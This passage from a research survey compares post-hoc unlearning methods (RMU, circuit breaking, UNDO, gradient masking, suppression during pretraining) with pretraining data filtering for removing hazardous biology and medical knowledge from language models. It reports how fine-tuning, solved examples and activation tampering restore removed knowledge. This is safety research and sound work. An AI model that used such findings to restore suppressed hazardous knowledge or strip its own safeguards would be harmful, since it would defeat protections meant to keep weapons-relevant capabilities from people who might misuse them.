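Results were less impressive on WMDP, where the experiments used Gemma 2, a downloaded model with two billion weights. Limited resources kept distillation to 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount used to pretrain the model. Even with light damage (α = 0.25), MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 49%, and at α = 0.6 it stayed at 25%, the level of guessing. UNDO made the unlearned models slower to relearn, but it traded off lost knowledge against general ability only about as well as competing methods did. There was no retrained Gemma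 for comparison, so we don't know how far UNDO fell short of retraining.

Fabien Roger, who co-wrote an earlier paper on whether unlearning removes information from weights, objected that distilling an unlearned model is much like filtering. In his view, an RMU model contains an implicit classifier, because it produces noise when it detects harmful text and otherwise behaves as before. A developer could instead train an ordinary classifier on the same few labelled examples and use it to decide where the student should learn from noise. Roger also considered UNDO compute-intensive, since achieving half of the possible robustness took about 30% of the compute needed for retraining.

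Addie Foote replied that a teacher's predictions can reveal what it has learned even on harmless text. Suppose a company has data centres in two cities, and a developer who wants the student to learn about only one of them filters out every sentence about the other. Where a remaining sentence names the permitted city, a teacher that has learned about both will still give both names a high probability, and the student can learn both. Unlearning, by contrast, changes the teacher's predictions. Foote reported a preliminary experiment on simple stories in which a student learned the unwanted material from its teacher even though the text used for distillation had been filtered. In the Korean task, filtering the text did work.

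Roger expected an RMU model to leak in the same way, because its predictions on harmless text should be almost the same as the original's. Neither side had tested this. The proposed remedy also showed a weakness in the story experiment. After the team unlearned a model's ability to tell stories involving trees and distilled it into a smaller one, the student still relearned quickly. Bruce Lee pointed out that distilling an unlearned model has a practical advantage over filtering, whoever is right about RMU. A developer can test the unlearned teacher before distilling it, but sees the full effect of a filter only after pretraining.

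In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later personal account, Lee doubts that any low-compute method can remove a skill so thoroughly that a determined attacker can't quickly restore it. He argues that a network's weights support many skills at once, so removing one means rebuilding much of the network, though he acknowledges that he has no formal argument for this. His team's clearest evidence comes from small models for which the unwanted skill made up a large part of the training data, including half the text in the language task. A narrower body of knowledge, such as a few facts about one virus, might be easier to remove.

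## How do unlearned and filtered models differ when both are trained on the missing material?

O'Brien and colleagues tested relearning with dangerous biology, a narrower subject than Korean, and used much larger models. They compared the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* with copies of the unfiltered model that had undergone circuit breaking. At first, neither kind had clearly less of the knowledge than the other. After further training, the circuit-broken models regained it, but the filtered models largely did not.

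### Scores before any further training

O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breaking because an earlier benchmark had ranked it the hardest post-hoc method to undo. They also tried a version with latent adversarial training, which trains the model to withhold the unwanted answers even while its activations are being altered to bring them out as strongly as possible.

| Test of dangerous biology | Which models scored lower |
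|---|---|
| Multiple choice, robust set | Circuit breaking |
| Cloze test | Filtering |
| Questions preceded by 16 solved examples | Circuit breaking |
| Questions with extra text that a program had optimised to draw out right answers | Filtering, on average |

Both approaches had similarly small effects on general knowledge. Circuit breaking appeared to remove more than the other approach when measured with multiple-choice questions alone, but less when measured with cloze questions alone.

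An unlearned model can score lower than a filtered model without having forgotten more. Circuit breaking probably disrupts how a model processes any text on the subject, since it keeps the model from using even an abstract in its prompt. The disruption would extend to the clues in the answers that may have kept the filtered models above chance.

### Training on unrelated text

The models differed most clearly when O'Brien and colleagues trained them on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles used as harmless, unrelated material. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change, but circuit breaking, with or without the adversarial training, quickly stopped working.

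The filtered models serve as a control, because they would have improved too if WikiText had taught the models the answers. The circuit-broken models must therefore have recovered knowledge that was already in their weights. An ordinary relearning test is harder to interpret, because a model that trains on virology papers may be recovering old knowledge or learning it for the first time.

The way O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking makes this result less surprising. They trained small additions to the network at six of its 32 layers and left the original weights unchanged, including whatever biology knowledge those weights held. Further training only had to disturb the effect of the additions. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could accidentally remove the safeguard.

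### Training on the missing papers

For the main relearning test, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on the sensitive papers that had supplied their word list. Li and colleagues had written WMDP questions from some of these papers, so the training text contained some of the answers. Each run made two passes over the papers, a total of 305 million tokens in about 10,000 training steps. Each model went through four runs, two that updated all the weights and two that trained only a small set of added weights with LoRA.

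The filtered models resisted for all 10,000 steps, which O'Brien and colleagues put at more than ten times the resistance of the circuit-broken models. Ten earlier studies of similar attacks on models with at least a billion weights had stopped sooner, after 8 to 3,000 steps.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much training. A run took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to train for 100 steps could almost certainly train for thousands. They expect the text to be harder to obtain than the compute. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP questions and papers, which are fairly harmless, and a collection of dangerous documents would take more expertise to assemble. Nobody has measured how the quality of such a collection affects how fast a model relearns.

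One kind of tampering worked better on the filtered models. When O'Brien and colleagues altered the activations instead of the weights, the filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but their cloze scores did not. The researchers suspect that the alteration taught the models a general way to guess at multiple-choice questions. If so, the higher scores reveal little about the models' knowledge of biology, which is another reason to include a test without answer choices.

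Developers can also combine the two methods. Using solved examples or altered activations to extract answers was harder on filtered models with circuit breaking than on models with filtering alone. The two kinds of model did about equally well on the other tests. But no model withstood further training combined with a relevant passage in the prompt.

The ranking was different for behaviour. In the models from *Safety Pretraining*, filtering added little resistance to harmful training, but circuit breaking was effective. Filtering even made them more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained examples of compliance.

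### How much training makes up the difference?

O'Brien and colleagues fixed the amount of training and measured accuracy. Other researchers have instead counted how many tokens of on-topic text a model needs before its loss on that subject is as low as the unfiltered model's. This count can be called tokens to parity.

Rathi and Radford used it to compare RMU with their three ways of filtering out medicine. They trained each model on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, and picked the learning rate that brought it to parity soonest. At 1.8 billion weights, the model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to reach parity, the one with token masking needed 3 times as many, and the one with token removal needed 13 times as many.

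A test before this training would have ranked RMU as the most effective method, because its loss on medical text was about 10.7, three times that of the token-removal model. Assigning every token in the vocabulary the same probability would give a loss of about 11.5, so RMU had made the network's predictions on medical text nearly useless. During training, RMU's loss fell steeply within a couple of steps, whereas the filtered models improved gradually.

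The margin over document filtering is small compared with the tenfold difference in *Deep Ignorance*, even though O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents. The experiments differ in subject, post-hoc method, model size and measure of success, so the two ratios don't contradict each other. Still, saying that filtering beats unlearning by a factor of ten oversimplifies the evidence. In Rathi and Radford's results, the choice of filter changed the number of tokens needed to reach parity by a factor of almost nine.

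### Confining the knowledge to chosen weights

A third approach, besides filtering and post-hoc unlearning, is to train the model on an unwanted document but control which weights the document can change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a version they call selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*.

Before training, they reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. The next step depends on how a classifier has labelled each document:

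- **Unwanted subject:** the document may change only the reserved weights.
- **Clearly another subject:** the program sets the reserved weights to zero while the model reads the document, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- **Uncertain:** the document trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently, which should remove the subject.

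Gradient masking is meant to cope with classifier errors. When a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it like any other text. With gradient masking, the model already relies mostly on the reserved weights for biology, so an unlabelled article tends to change those weights, and removing them also removes its effect. Shilov and colleagues tested this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject and deliberately leaving some Spanish stories unlabelled. At every error rate above zero, their method left the model worse at Spanish than filtering did, but also worse at English.

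They then trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment.

| Method | Tokens to parity on biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Gradient masking | 92 million |

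Gradient masking was therefore about seven times as resistant as RMU but no more resistant than strict filtering. It preserved other knowledge better than filtering did, since for a given loss on other subjects, including those closest to biology, its loss on biology was higher than either filtered model's. However, training it to the same general ability took about 6% more computation.

### Suppressing the subject during pretraining

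Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model that resisted relearning more than filtering alone achieves. They first used a classifier to remove the documents it rated most medical, which made up 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of the removed documents. These steps trained the model to predict medical text badly while it was still learning everything else, and they added about 2% to the computation.

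Glarou and Jaggi trained models of four sizes and counted the PubMed tokens each needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed. Here they applied RMU to the filtered model, not to the unfiltered one as in the earlier comparisons.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token removal | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
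| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, suppression during pretraining multiplied the number of tokens needed to reach parity by about 20. The timing seems to matter more than the training objective. At 521 million weights, suppression during pretraining multiplied the count by 13.5, but when Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to the same documents after pretraining, the count rose by only 6%. The two procedures also protected general knowledge differently, with an extra loss term after pretraining and with interleaved ordinary training steps during it.

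In another of Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, testing models before relearning gave the wrong ranking. Training programs use running averages of past updates to help choose the next one, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When the two shared their averages, a model with 224 million weights finished pretraining with a loss on medical text about 25 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 8 above when the averages were separate. Yet the model with shared averages was easier to retrain, needing 2.5 times as many tokens as the filtered model instead of 3.4 times. Nearly all of its additional loss vanished in the first few steps of retraining.

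Suppression did some damage to biology, the nearest subject Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep. At the largest size, the loss on correct answers to biology questions was 0.59 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. The extra resistance was also limited, since every model reached parity and the suppressed model needed only 0.01% as many tokens as it had seen in pretraining. When Glarou and Jaggi trained their two largest models for longer, the suppressed models stayed worse at medical questions than the filtered ones, but by the end they were no longer worse than the models with token removal.

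For a developer worried about weapons, a model that relearns 20 times more slowly than a filtered one is an improvement. By the retraining standard, it relearns too slowly, because the medical documents influenced its weights through gradient ascent and made it slower than a model that had never seen them. A researcher judging unlearning would therefore use the model with filtering alone as the reference, even though that model relearns the material faster.

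### What has a model relearned at parity?

The token counts in these experiments are hard to reconcile. Filtered models with 224 million weights reached parity after 0.12 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's test, while filtered models of about the same size needed 85 to 92 million in Shilov and colleagues' test. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models were still resistant after 305 million tokens. Only ratios within one experiment mean much, and even those depend on what the researchers measure.

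Loss on PubMed articles reflects much more than medical knowledge, since a model can also lower it by learning the layout of a research abstract, the usual abbreviations and common phrases. Before any relearning, the largest filtered model's loss on PubMed was only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's, so it had little to make up. The RMU model started 4.05 above the unfiltered model but needed only about 50% more tokens than the filtered model.

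Glarou and Jaggi also measured how well the models predicted the correct answers to medical questions at the point of parity on PubMed text. The table gives the extra loss per answer token, relative to the unfiltered model, for models with 521 million weights.

| Method | Before relearning | At parity on PubMed text |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token removal | 2.64 | 2.34 |
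| Filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Filtering with suppression | 5.33 | 2.32 |

The filtered model had caught up on medical text without getting any better at medical questions. An extra loss of 1.54 means it gave each token of a correct answer, on average, only about a fifth of the probability the unfiltered model did. It had apparently learned how medical articles are written but few of the facts. This probably explains much of why it caught up on text after a fraction of a million tokens, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, which were tested on answering questions, resisted retraining for so long.

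Before relearning, the RMU model was far worse at medical questions than the filtered model from which Glarou and Jaggi had made it. By parity, it was nearly back to that model's level. It reached parity after 0.16 million tokens, or about four training steps of 40,960 tokens each. Four steps are far too few to teach a network much medicine, but they were enough to reverse most of the drop in performance that RMU had caused.

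Small ratios call for caution because they can come from a difference of only a few training steps. At the largest size, the filtered model reached parity after the equivalent of two and a half steps and the RMU model after fewer than four, so the ratio of 1.47 between them amounts to about one step. Suppression took about 51 steps, a much clearer difference.

### Were the comparisons fair?

A poorly tuned unlearning method will look weak compared with filtering. Rathi and Radford used one RMU setting for all their model sizes, including how strongly it pushes activations toward a random vector. Glarou and Jaggi point out that activations typically differ in size between models, so the same strength has a different effect in each. In Rathi and Radford's results, resistance to relearning fell faster with model size for RMU than for filtering, and the fixed setting could be part of the reason.

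Glarou and Jaggi searched for good RMU settings at each model size and kept those that took longest to undo, even where these reduced general ability more than suppression did. Undoing the tuned method took 34% to 47% more tokens than undoing filtering alone, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. Tuning therefore removes some doubt about RMU's weakness but leaves open whether that weakness worsens with scale, particularly since they applied RMU to models that were already filtered.

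The amount of data matters too. Glarou and Jaggi gave RMU as many tokens of medical text as suppression used during pretraining, so its failure isn't due to a shortage of examples. Rathi and Radford gave RMU about 8 million tokens, but report that the loss on medical text had begun to level off well before the end. Neither experiment equalised the computation. RMU takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to pretrain a filtered model. This difference matters more to a developer choosing a safeguard than to someone who only wants to know whether the unlearned model resembles one that never saw the data.

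The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, affected the counts about as much as some of the methods did. Glarou and Jaggi used Muon, a recent optimiser, for the experiments in the tables above. With the more common AdamW, the filtered model with 113 million weights took 0.27 million tokens to reach parity instead of 0.13 million, and suppression multiplied the count by 1.9 instead of 3. In the larger models, which they had pretrained with Muon, RMU was no harder to undo when applied with AdamW.

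Few of these experiments show how much the results vary by chance. O'Brien and colleagues ran four relearning tests per model, and Glarou and Jaggi averaged three for their main results, but each pretrained only one model per recipe. A factor of 20 is unlikely to be due to the training seed. The difference between 85 and 92 million tokens could easily be, and perhaps the factor of 1.5 between RMU and document filtering could be too.

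The results also depend on the strength of the relearning test. Rathi and Radford chose the learning rate separately for each model to make relearning as fast as possible, as did Glarou and Jaggi. O'Brien and colleagues also tuned their attacks, but in a later experiment they found that a small change to the training schedule made relearning slightly more effective. They say that such tests show only what a particular attempt achieved, and that a better attempt might elicit more from the filtered models.

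The choice of post-hoc methods is the largest gap. RMU and circuit breaking both date from 2024. O'Brien and colleagues treated circuit breaking as the strongest available method, but Glarou and Jaggi found that circuit breaking, gradient ascent and SimNPO (a simpler relative of NPO) were all less resistant than RMU. So the ranking of post-hoc methods isn't settled even among these older methods.

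Neither comparison includes TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated attempts to retrain it. O'Brien and colleagues left it out because it is delicate and takes a lot of compute, and because earlier studies had found that it made models less fluent and that fine-tuning could still undo it. Glarou and Jaggi leave it to future work. UNDO, the distillation procedure that came close to a retrained model's resistance in small experiments, is also missing from both. Applying UNDO to the released unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, and then training the result and the filtered models on unrelated text, would be a harder test of whether post-hoc unlearning can match filtering.

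## How far is a filtered model from the retrained model it stands in for?

The relearning experiments treated filtered models as if they had never been trained on a subject. Strictly, none of them is a retrained model, because the filters missed some relevant documents and removed some harmless ones.

How much these mistakes matter depends on which retrained model the researcher has in mind, and Triantafillou and colleagues point out that there are two candidates. Suppose the forget set F contains some of the training examples of a topic, and F-full contains all of them. The two possible references are then:

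- **Untraining:** Train(D without F)
- **Unlearning,** in the narrower sense they propose: Train(D without F-full)

They illustrate the difference with a training set of simple shapes, all of which the original model classifies correctly. The forget set is one star and two circles. A model retrained without those three shapes still recognises the two circles because it has learned from many others, but it gets the star wrong because the training set has fewer other stars. A model retrained without any circles or stars gets all of them wrong. The two references coincide only if the forget set already contains every example of the topic.

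A filtered model is an attempt at Train(D without F-full). O'Brien and colleagues started from 24,453 sensitive papers, which correspond to F. Their word list removed 34.5 million pretraining documents, which are an estimate of F-full. A post-hoc method given the same papers has to generalise from them to the whole topic itself, and many methods were not designed to do that. Triantafillou and colleagues describe experiments on corrupted training data in which methods built for a complete list of the bad examples failed badly when given only part of it.

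A filtered model is the wrong reference for one person's deletion request. If a patient's record is one of a million medical documents, the right reference is a model retrained without that record but with the other 999,999. A model filtered to remove medical documents is trained on almost none of them, so an unlearned model that matched the filtered one would have lost most of its medical knowledge when only one record had to be removed.

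The original model may be a much better stand-in here. Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorisation score to describe how much a model's success on an example depends on having trained on it:

memorisation = Pr[Train(D) gets the example right] − Pr[Train(D without the example) gets it right]

The probabilities are over repeated training runs. Suppose models complete a line of the patient's record correctly in 90% of runs that include the record and 88% of runs that leave it out. The score is 0.02, and if the record also has little effect on the model's other answers, the original model is already close to the retrained one. If the figures are 90% and 5%, the score is 0.85, and the original model is a poor reference too.

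The two goals also need different tests. A membership inference test suits the patient's request. It isn't enough for removing dangerous knowledge, because the model could pass it on every listed paper and still retain that knowledge from unlisted papers.

### What the filter misses and what it deletes by mistake

Two numbers describe a filter's errors. Recall is the share of relevant documents that it removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are relevant. The document filter that Glarou and Jaggi used to remove medicine had a recall of 99% and a precision of 45%. In a corpus with 1,000,000 medical documents, the filter would give these results:

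- Medical documents removed: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- Medical documents left: 10,000
- All documents removed: 990,000 / 0.45 = 2,200,000
- Harmless documents removed: 2,200,000 − 990,000 = 1,210,000

The filtered model would therefore be missing more harmless documents than medical ones. Glarou and Jaggi chose this threshold on purpose, because the model can keep learning from any medical document that gets through. They could instead have maximised F1, a score that balances the two kinds of error:

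F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At that threshold, 15% of the medical documents would stay. The F1 score was 0.78, which implies a precision of about 72%.

| Per 1,000,000 medical documents | Threshold used | Threshold that maximises F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical documents left | 10,000 | 150,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 1,210,000 | about 330,000 |

Filtering at the F1 threshold misclassifies fewer than half as many documents in total, but it leaves in 15 times as many medical documents that the reference model should never have seen.

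Even the 99% is uncertain, because it measures agreement with labels from a language model, Qwen3. Glarou and Jaggi checked Qwen3 against 300 documents they had labelled by hand, and its F1 score was 0.89. If Qwen3 recognised 89% of the truly medical documents, it would have missed 110,000 out of a million, and we can't tell from the 99% how many of those the filter removed. The number left in the corpus could then be from about 9,000 to 119,000.

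Researchers also have to decide what belongs in F-full, and they could reasonably make different choices. Glarou and Jaggi's definition of medicine, which follows Rathi and Radford, leaves out psychiatry, pregnancy, public health and epidemiology, and their labels put animal medicine in a separate class. A model filtered by this definition may have been trained on a great deal of text about epidemics and depression. Shilov and colleagues assigned each Wikipedia article to a single subject, so their weak filter kept any biology in articles classified as medicine.

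The filtering errors in *Deep Ignorance* are harder to estimate. The word list had a recall of 98% on two test sets, with a precision of 58% on one and 44% on the other, but O'Brien and colleagues did not measure recall or precision on the real corpus. One test set contained only documents based on scientific papers. The other also included ordinary web pages, but only ones the word list had already flagged, so the test could not count any web pages the list had missed.

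Those pages do give a rough idea of the word list's precision on web text. Llama 3.3 classified about 8,500 of the roughly 75,000 pages it checked, or 11%, as relevant. If the checked pages were typical, the word list removed roughly 4 million relevant documents and 30 million harmless ones from the pretraining corpus.

O'Brien and colleagues print some of the documents their filters removed. Even when a classifier checked the documents flagged by the word list, the filters removed a news article about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopaedia entry on a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Losing such documents hardly affected scores on general benchmarks, but it could matter in a narrower comparison. If a researcher tested both models on the economic effects of COVID-19, the unlearned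 model might seem to have forgotten too little only because the filtered model's training data lacked harmless documents on the subject.

### How much can a small remainder teach?

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missed documents using their English and Spanish stories, because they knew the language of each one. The model's loss on Spanish fell quickly when a filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories. They compared a perfect filter with one that missed 1%, or about 7 million tokens by their figures.

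With the same 1% unlabelled, the paper's gradient masking method, which confines a subject to reserved weights, produced a model almost as bad at Spanish as the one trained with the perfect filter. Its English was slightly worse. So when labels are incomplete, a model trained with gradient masking may match the true retrained model more closely than a filtered model does on the unwanted subject, but less closely on everything else.

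Shilov and colleagues also left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A filtered model learns from all of these tokens in the ordinary way. With gradient masking, the model learned about as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled total. They report that gradient routing, the earlier technique they built on, still worked when only half of the unwanted examples had been identified, a setting in which filtering fails.

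Rathi and Radford are more optimistic about filtering with imperfect labels. They found that labeling errors made filtering less effective, but that even a poor classifier could work well if they lowered its threshold, so that it removed more harmless text along with the medical text, and trained with enough compute. That may be a good trade for a safeguard, but it introduces a different error in a reference model, which then misses harmless text that the retrained model would have seen.

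The main experiments used the threshold that maximises F1, so the document filter probably let some medical documents through. This may partly explain why document filtering gave a much smaller compute slowdown than token removal. Token removal also catches medical sentences in documents about other subjects, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

Larger models may need more accurate filters. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. That research found that the number of examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If documents that a filter misses work the same way, a filter that is accurate enough for a small model could be too weak for a large one.

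But Spanish is probably a hard case. A few million tokens of simple stories contain most of the common words and grammar, so a model can learn a lot of the language from 1% of the text. By contrast, a model trained on 1% of virology papers would mostly learn the facts in those papers.

The relearning results in *Deep Ignorance* support this. If the word list missed 2% of the relevant web pages, the share it missed in the tests, about 80,000 stayed in the corpus. At the corpus's average document length, they would contain around 100 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues later trained the filtered models on three times as many tokens of much more concentrated text, and the models still did not catch up with the unfiltered one. That many missed documents therefore probably added little to the filtered models' scores, although later training may not teach a model in quite the same way as pretraining.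 The 2% figure is more doubtful, because the true share could be much higher on web pages.

### Filling the gap that deletion leaves

A filtered corpus is shorter than the original, so "the same procedure" in the usual definition is ambiguous. It could mean one pass over the remaining text, which gives a shorter training run, or the same number of training steps, which requires repeated or additional text.

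O'Brien and colleagues kept the number of tokens the same by repeating some text and, in the weak filter's annealing stage, adding replacement documents. If the documents the word list removed were of average length, the filtered models were trained a second time on about 9% of the remaining pretraining documents. A model retrained with one pass over the retain set would not have been trained on any repeated or replacement text.

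This makes a filtered model slightly better at other subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the loss on general text was 0.02 to 0.03 lower for filtered models than for unfiltered models of the same size. Shilov and colleagues also found that filtering lowered the loss on general knowledge, which they attribute to the filtered models spending more of their training on it.

An unlearned model starts from the unfiltered model, so it has trained less on those other subjects than a filtered model has. It could therefore look slightly worse in general knowledge even if the unlearning method did no damage. A researcher could avoid this by also training a filtered model for only one pass, or by comparing each model's general loss with the unfiltered model's. The problem is negligible when the filter removes a single record, but Glarou and Jaggi's filter removed 20% of all tokens.

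### A different training run

A filtered model usually comes from a single training run, and another run of the same recipe would give a somewhat different model. Shilov and colleagues averaged their Wikipedia losses over three runs, but their models were small.

Reusing the unfiltered model's seed does not remove this source of difference. If a filter deletes a document near the beginning of the corpus, the documents after it move into different batches, and every later update changes. The filtered model then differs from the unfiltered one both because it wasn't trained on the deleted document and because it was trained on the rest in a different order.

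The four filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* give a rough idea of how much the choice of filter and chance differences between training runs together affect the scores. In each of the two training stages, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data using either the word list alone or the word list plus the classifier. The four models scored between 34.0% and 36.8% on the robust WMDP questions, compared with 43.0% for the unfiltered model, and between 24.4% and 26.8% on the cloze test, compared with 36.3%. On each test, the filtered models' scores differed by less than three points, much less than the effect of filtering itself.

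The four models varied far more on LAMBADA, from 47.3% to 54.1%, so a five-point gap on that benchmark would be poor evidence that unlearning had damaged a model.

### What a model can work out for itself

The reference should include whatever a retrained model can infer about a topic from related subjects. Triantafillou and colleagues leave this out of their drawing, where they assume that a model retrained without circles or stars gets every circle and star wrong.

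An imperfect filter changes how much a model can infer. The filter may delete harmless biology that the model could have reasoned from, or miss relevant papers that let the model learn some answers directly.

These errors can cancel out in a score. Suppose a true retrained model would answer 340 of 1,000 questions correctly. A filtered model might get 30 of those wrong because the filter removed the harmless biology behind them, and get 30 others right because the filter missed papers that contain the answers, so it would also score 340. An unlearned model that gave exactly the same answers as the filtered model would look perfect, but it would differ from the retrained model on 60 questions. Comparing answers question by question wouldn't reveal this either, because the comparison would still be with the filtered model.

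The strict and weak filters in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment raise the same problem. The strict filter also removed articles on neighbouring subjects, and its model had a higher loss on biology than the weak filter's model. Some of those extra articles must have contained biology, which a researcher would want out of the reference model's training data. Others may only have helped the model infer biology, and those should have stayed. The difference in loss combines both effects.

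### The same papers in the filter and the tests

O'Brien and colleagues relied on the sensitive papers that came with WMDP at almost every stage. These papers supplied the terms for the word list, training examples for the classifier, material for some of the test questions and all the text for the relearning test.

The filter therefore probably works best on the material that the tests cover. A filtered model could have learned a good deal about dangerous biology from other sources that describe it in different terms, and these tests might not detect it. WMDP scores fell almost to chance, and O'Brien and colleagues infer from this that their filters caught enough of the relevant text. That inference is reasonable for the topics WMDP covers, but the scores are weak evidence about the rest of the subject.

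In the relearning test, the overlap gave the filtered models an unusually good chance to learn the answers, which makes their slow progress more impressive. But the word list had also removed documents that used these papers' technical vocabulary, so the models may have had to learn many of the terms before they could learn the facts. They might relearn faster from a textbook or lectures that explained the same facts in words they already knew. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this.

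Repeating the relearning test with only the roughly 9,200 papers that did not contribute to the word list would be a partial check. Using text from an unrelated source would be a stronger check, because those papers probably share most of their vocabulary with the papers that did contribute.

Glarou and Jaggi's experiments come closer to this. They trained their classifier on educational web pages, ran the relearning test on PubMed articles, and also used external medical exams. But for their measurements on web text, the same classifier filtered the corpus and labeled which test documents were medical. They acknowledge that the filter and those measurements may therefore miss the same medical content.

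### Abilities that no set of documents defines

A better filter can reduce many of these errors, but only if F-full exists. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to topics and behaviours with a well-defined set of training examples to leave out. They give edge detection as an ability that this excludes. An image model can learn to find edges from almost any picture, so there is no natural set of pictures to remove. If every picture that shows edges were removed, a retrained model would have little left to learn from.

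A language model can learn to follow an argument or plan a series of steps from novels, repair manuals and court judgments alike. No word list could identify all the documents that contributed to these abilities, and removing every document that might have contributed from the training data would leave a model bad at nearly everything.

Dangerous abilities can combine both kinds of learning. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions test factual knowledge, while helping someone with a biological weapon may also require a model to interpret images and use tools. The facts about a particular virus come from a fairly limited set of documents, so a filtered model can serve as a reference for removing them. The skill of working out why an experiment failed doesn't come from a limited set of documents that could be left out of training, so there is no retrained model to use as a reference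 for removing it, even with an unlimited budget.

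## Is retraining the right standard in the first place?

Critics object to the retraining standard even when the forget set is a simple list of texts. Some argue that common unlearning methods can't produce a model equivalent to a retrained one, or that nobody could verify it if they did. Others argue that a retrained model isn't what users and regulators need.

### Models that learned the same data in a different order

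Developers usually fine-tune a model in stages, for example on instructions first, then on company documents, then on refusals. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that the order of these stages prevents many unlearning methods from reproducing the retrained model. They call a method local if it uses only gradients from the forget set, where a gradient describes how changing each weight would change the loss. Gradient ascent and NPO are both local. A local method starts from weights shaped by the order of training, but it has no information about that order.

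Their proof concerns linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Each training stage fits one dataset while a penalty keeps the weights near their previous values. One model learns dataset A and then B, and the other learns B and then A. Both then go through gradient ascent on the same forget set with the same step size. The distance d between the models is the average squared difference between their predictions on m test examples. From some step onward, at every step t:

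d ≥ c × (1 + ρ)^(2t), where c = σ² × ‖PΔ‖² / (4m)

Δ is the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning, and ‖PΔ‖ is the size of its component in the directions the forget-set inputs cover. σ is the smallest effect that a unit change in those directions has on the test predictions. ρ is a growth rate that depends mainly on the step size and the forget-set inputs. For randomly drawn data, c and ρ are positive with probability 1 if there are at least as many test examples as forget-set examples. The two models' predictions therefore diverge exponentially.

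Gradient ascent on the same forget set can widen a small gap between two models. Suppose each model has a single weight θ and the forget set is one example with input 1 and target y, so the loss is (θ − y)². A step of gradient ascent with step size η changes θ to θ + 2η(θ − y). Subtracting one model's updated weight from the other's cancels y, so each step multiplies the gap between the weights by 1 + 2η. With η = 0.05 the factor is 1.1, and a gap of 0.01 becomes 1.17 after 50 steps and about 138 after 100.

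If unlearning succeeds when a model comes within distance ε of the retrained model, two models more than 4ε apart can't both succeed. After enough steps, at least one of them must fail.

The proof depends largely on the instability of gradient ascent. Gradient ascent would enlarge any initial difference in those directions, including one caused by a different random seed, and a long enough run would almost always move both models away from any fixed target. The two orders also share a retrained model only if the forget set is an entire stage. If the forget set is only part of A, retraining by the same procedure would keep each model's order, so each would have its own target.

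The experiments on language models avoid both problems, because they use short unlearning runs and a shared target. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. They kept the first three in that order and made four versions of each model, with the refusals first, second, third or last. They then unlearned the refusals with a local method, in one pass over that dataset. The four versions share one target, a retrained model that learns only the other three datasets, in the same order.

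The table shows how far gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal across the trained wording and 20 variants. Higher numbers mean more forgetting. The two largest models had a smaller learning rate, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Position of the refusals | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0.48 | 5.3 | 0.12 |
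| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 0.33 | 10.1 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 0.62 | 8.1 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.15 | 0.5 | −0.86 |

Unlearning was slowest when it came right after the model had learned the refusals, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. It appears in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, and both exceptions involve SimNPO on a Qwen model. In TOFU, unlearning also comes right after the model learns the facts, so methods might work faster on the same facts after some further training. The recency effect complicates Chew and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned facts fade faster than pretrained ones, because the newest material isn't always the easiest to remove.

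The order also affected what else the models lost. For the two largest models, the change in mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Some versions of the smaller Llama models made nearly identical predictions before unlearning but diverged within a few steps, so testing a model beforehand may not show how it will respond to unlearning.

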